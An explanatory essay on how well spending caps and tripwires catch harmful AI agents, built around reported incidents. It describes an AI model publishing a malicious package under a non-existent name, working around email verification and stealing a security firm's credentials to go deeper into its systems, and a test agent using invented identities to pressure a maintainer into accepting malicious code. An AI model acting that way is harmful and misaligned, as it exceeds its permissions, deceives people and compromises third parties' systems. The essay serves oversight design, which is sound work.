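The third incident shows how little a harmful action can cost. Claude Mythos 5 found instructions in its test environment for a company's developers to install a software package that didn't exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, so that the company's computers would install it.

Claude needed an email address to open a PyPI account, but the first email services it tried required a phone number. It tried several ways to get money for a number and failed. It then found a free email service that didn't ask for one, opened the account and published the package. The agent effectively already had a budget of zero for outside purchases, and it still did harm.

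The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent the company's login details to Claude, which used them to get further into the company's systems.

The search for an email account probably took more steps than publishing the package did, so a tight spending cap might have ended the run in time. But that would have been luck, because the cap would have been just as likely to stop a harmless run of the same length. Once the package was online, stopping Claude would have prevented the later break-in at the security company but would not have removed the package, which PyPI's security systems took down.

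Deceiving people is another harmful action that needs little money. IST describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. The agent invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who recognised the attempt and refused the code. Fake identities and persuasive messages cost very little, so a spending cap would be unlikely to stop the next attempt before somebody approved the code.

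### When the spending is the harm

A spending cap works best against theft of computing power. InfoQ reports that stolen Amazon keys cost a small agency $14,000 in a day, and that the agency noticed only when its card was charged. The operator of the DN42 agent also noticed only when their card was charged.

The agency expected its chatbot to cost less than $100, so ordinary use would almost never have triggered a cap set at that amount. At $14,000 a day, the attackers would have reached the cap in about ten minutes, and if it had taken effect ten minutes late, the total loss would have been about $200. But Amazon's billing figures are delayed, so the cap could have taken effect after the attackers had spent most of the money. An alert based on unusual model calls in Amazon's log would have been faster.

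This case passes most of the five tests because the harm and the cost are the same thing. The theft was also unusually easy to detect because the agency normally spent so little. A company that normally spends $7,380 a day with a hard cap of $15,000 could lose up to $7,620 a day to a thief without exceeding the cap. Smaller caps on each key would make such a theft easier to notice, since normal spending on most keys would be much lower.

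### Getting more from a cap

A developer who already has a spending cap can use it as a weak alarm for other kinds of harm with little extra work. The person who decides whether to resume a halted run can also check whether the agent contacted outside systems, used login details it was not given, created accounts or published anything. Without this check, they may assume the unfinished task was just difficult and approve more spending.

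The cap should cover related runs together, because agents that share files or messages can continue one another's work. In a large test, each group of tasks should have its own limit, in addition to the limit for the whole test. A group that suddenly costs much more than similar groups is then easier to notice than it would be in a single total for tens of thousands of agents.

Other tripwires should detect specific events, such as an unexpected outside connection, a new administrator account or a new cloud machine. Actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting data or publishing code, should require approval first, because even an immediate alarm may come too late. Microsoft's system checks each model call before sending it, and a similar check on tool calls could block these actions until a person approves them.

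Staff should also know who responds to an alarm and what happens if that person is unsure. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That rule might have changed the decision on 27 June, when staff saw the warning and let the test continue. Applying it every time a spending cap stops a run would be harder, because about 98% of the stops in the assumed example are false alarms. But a run that has reached its cap is already paused, so the reviewer can take longer without letting the agent continue.
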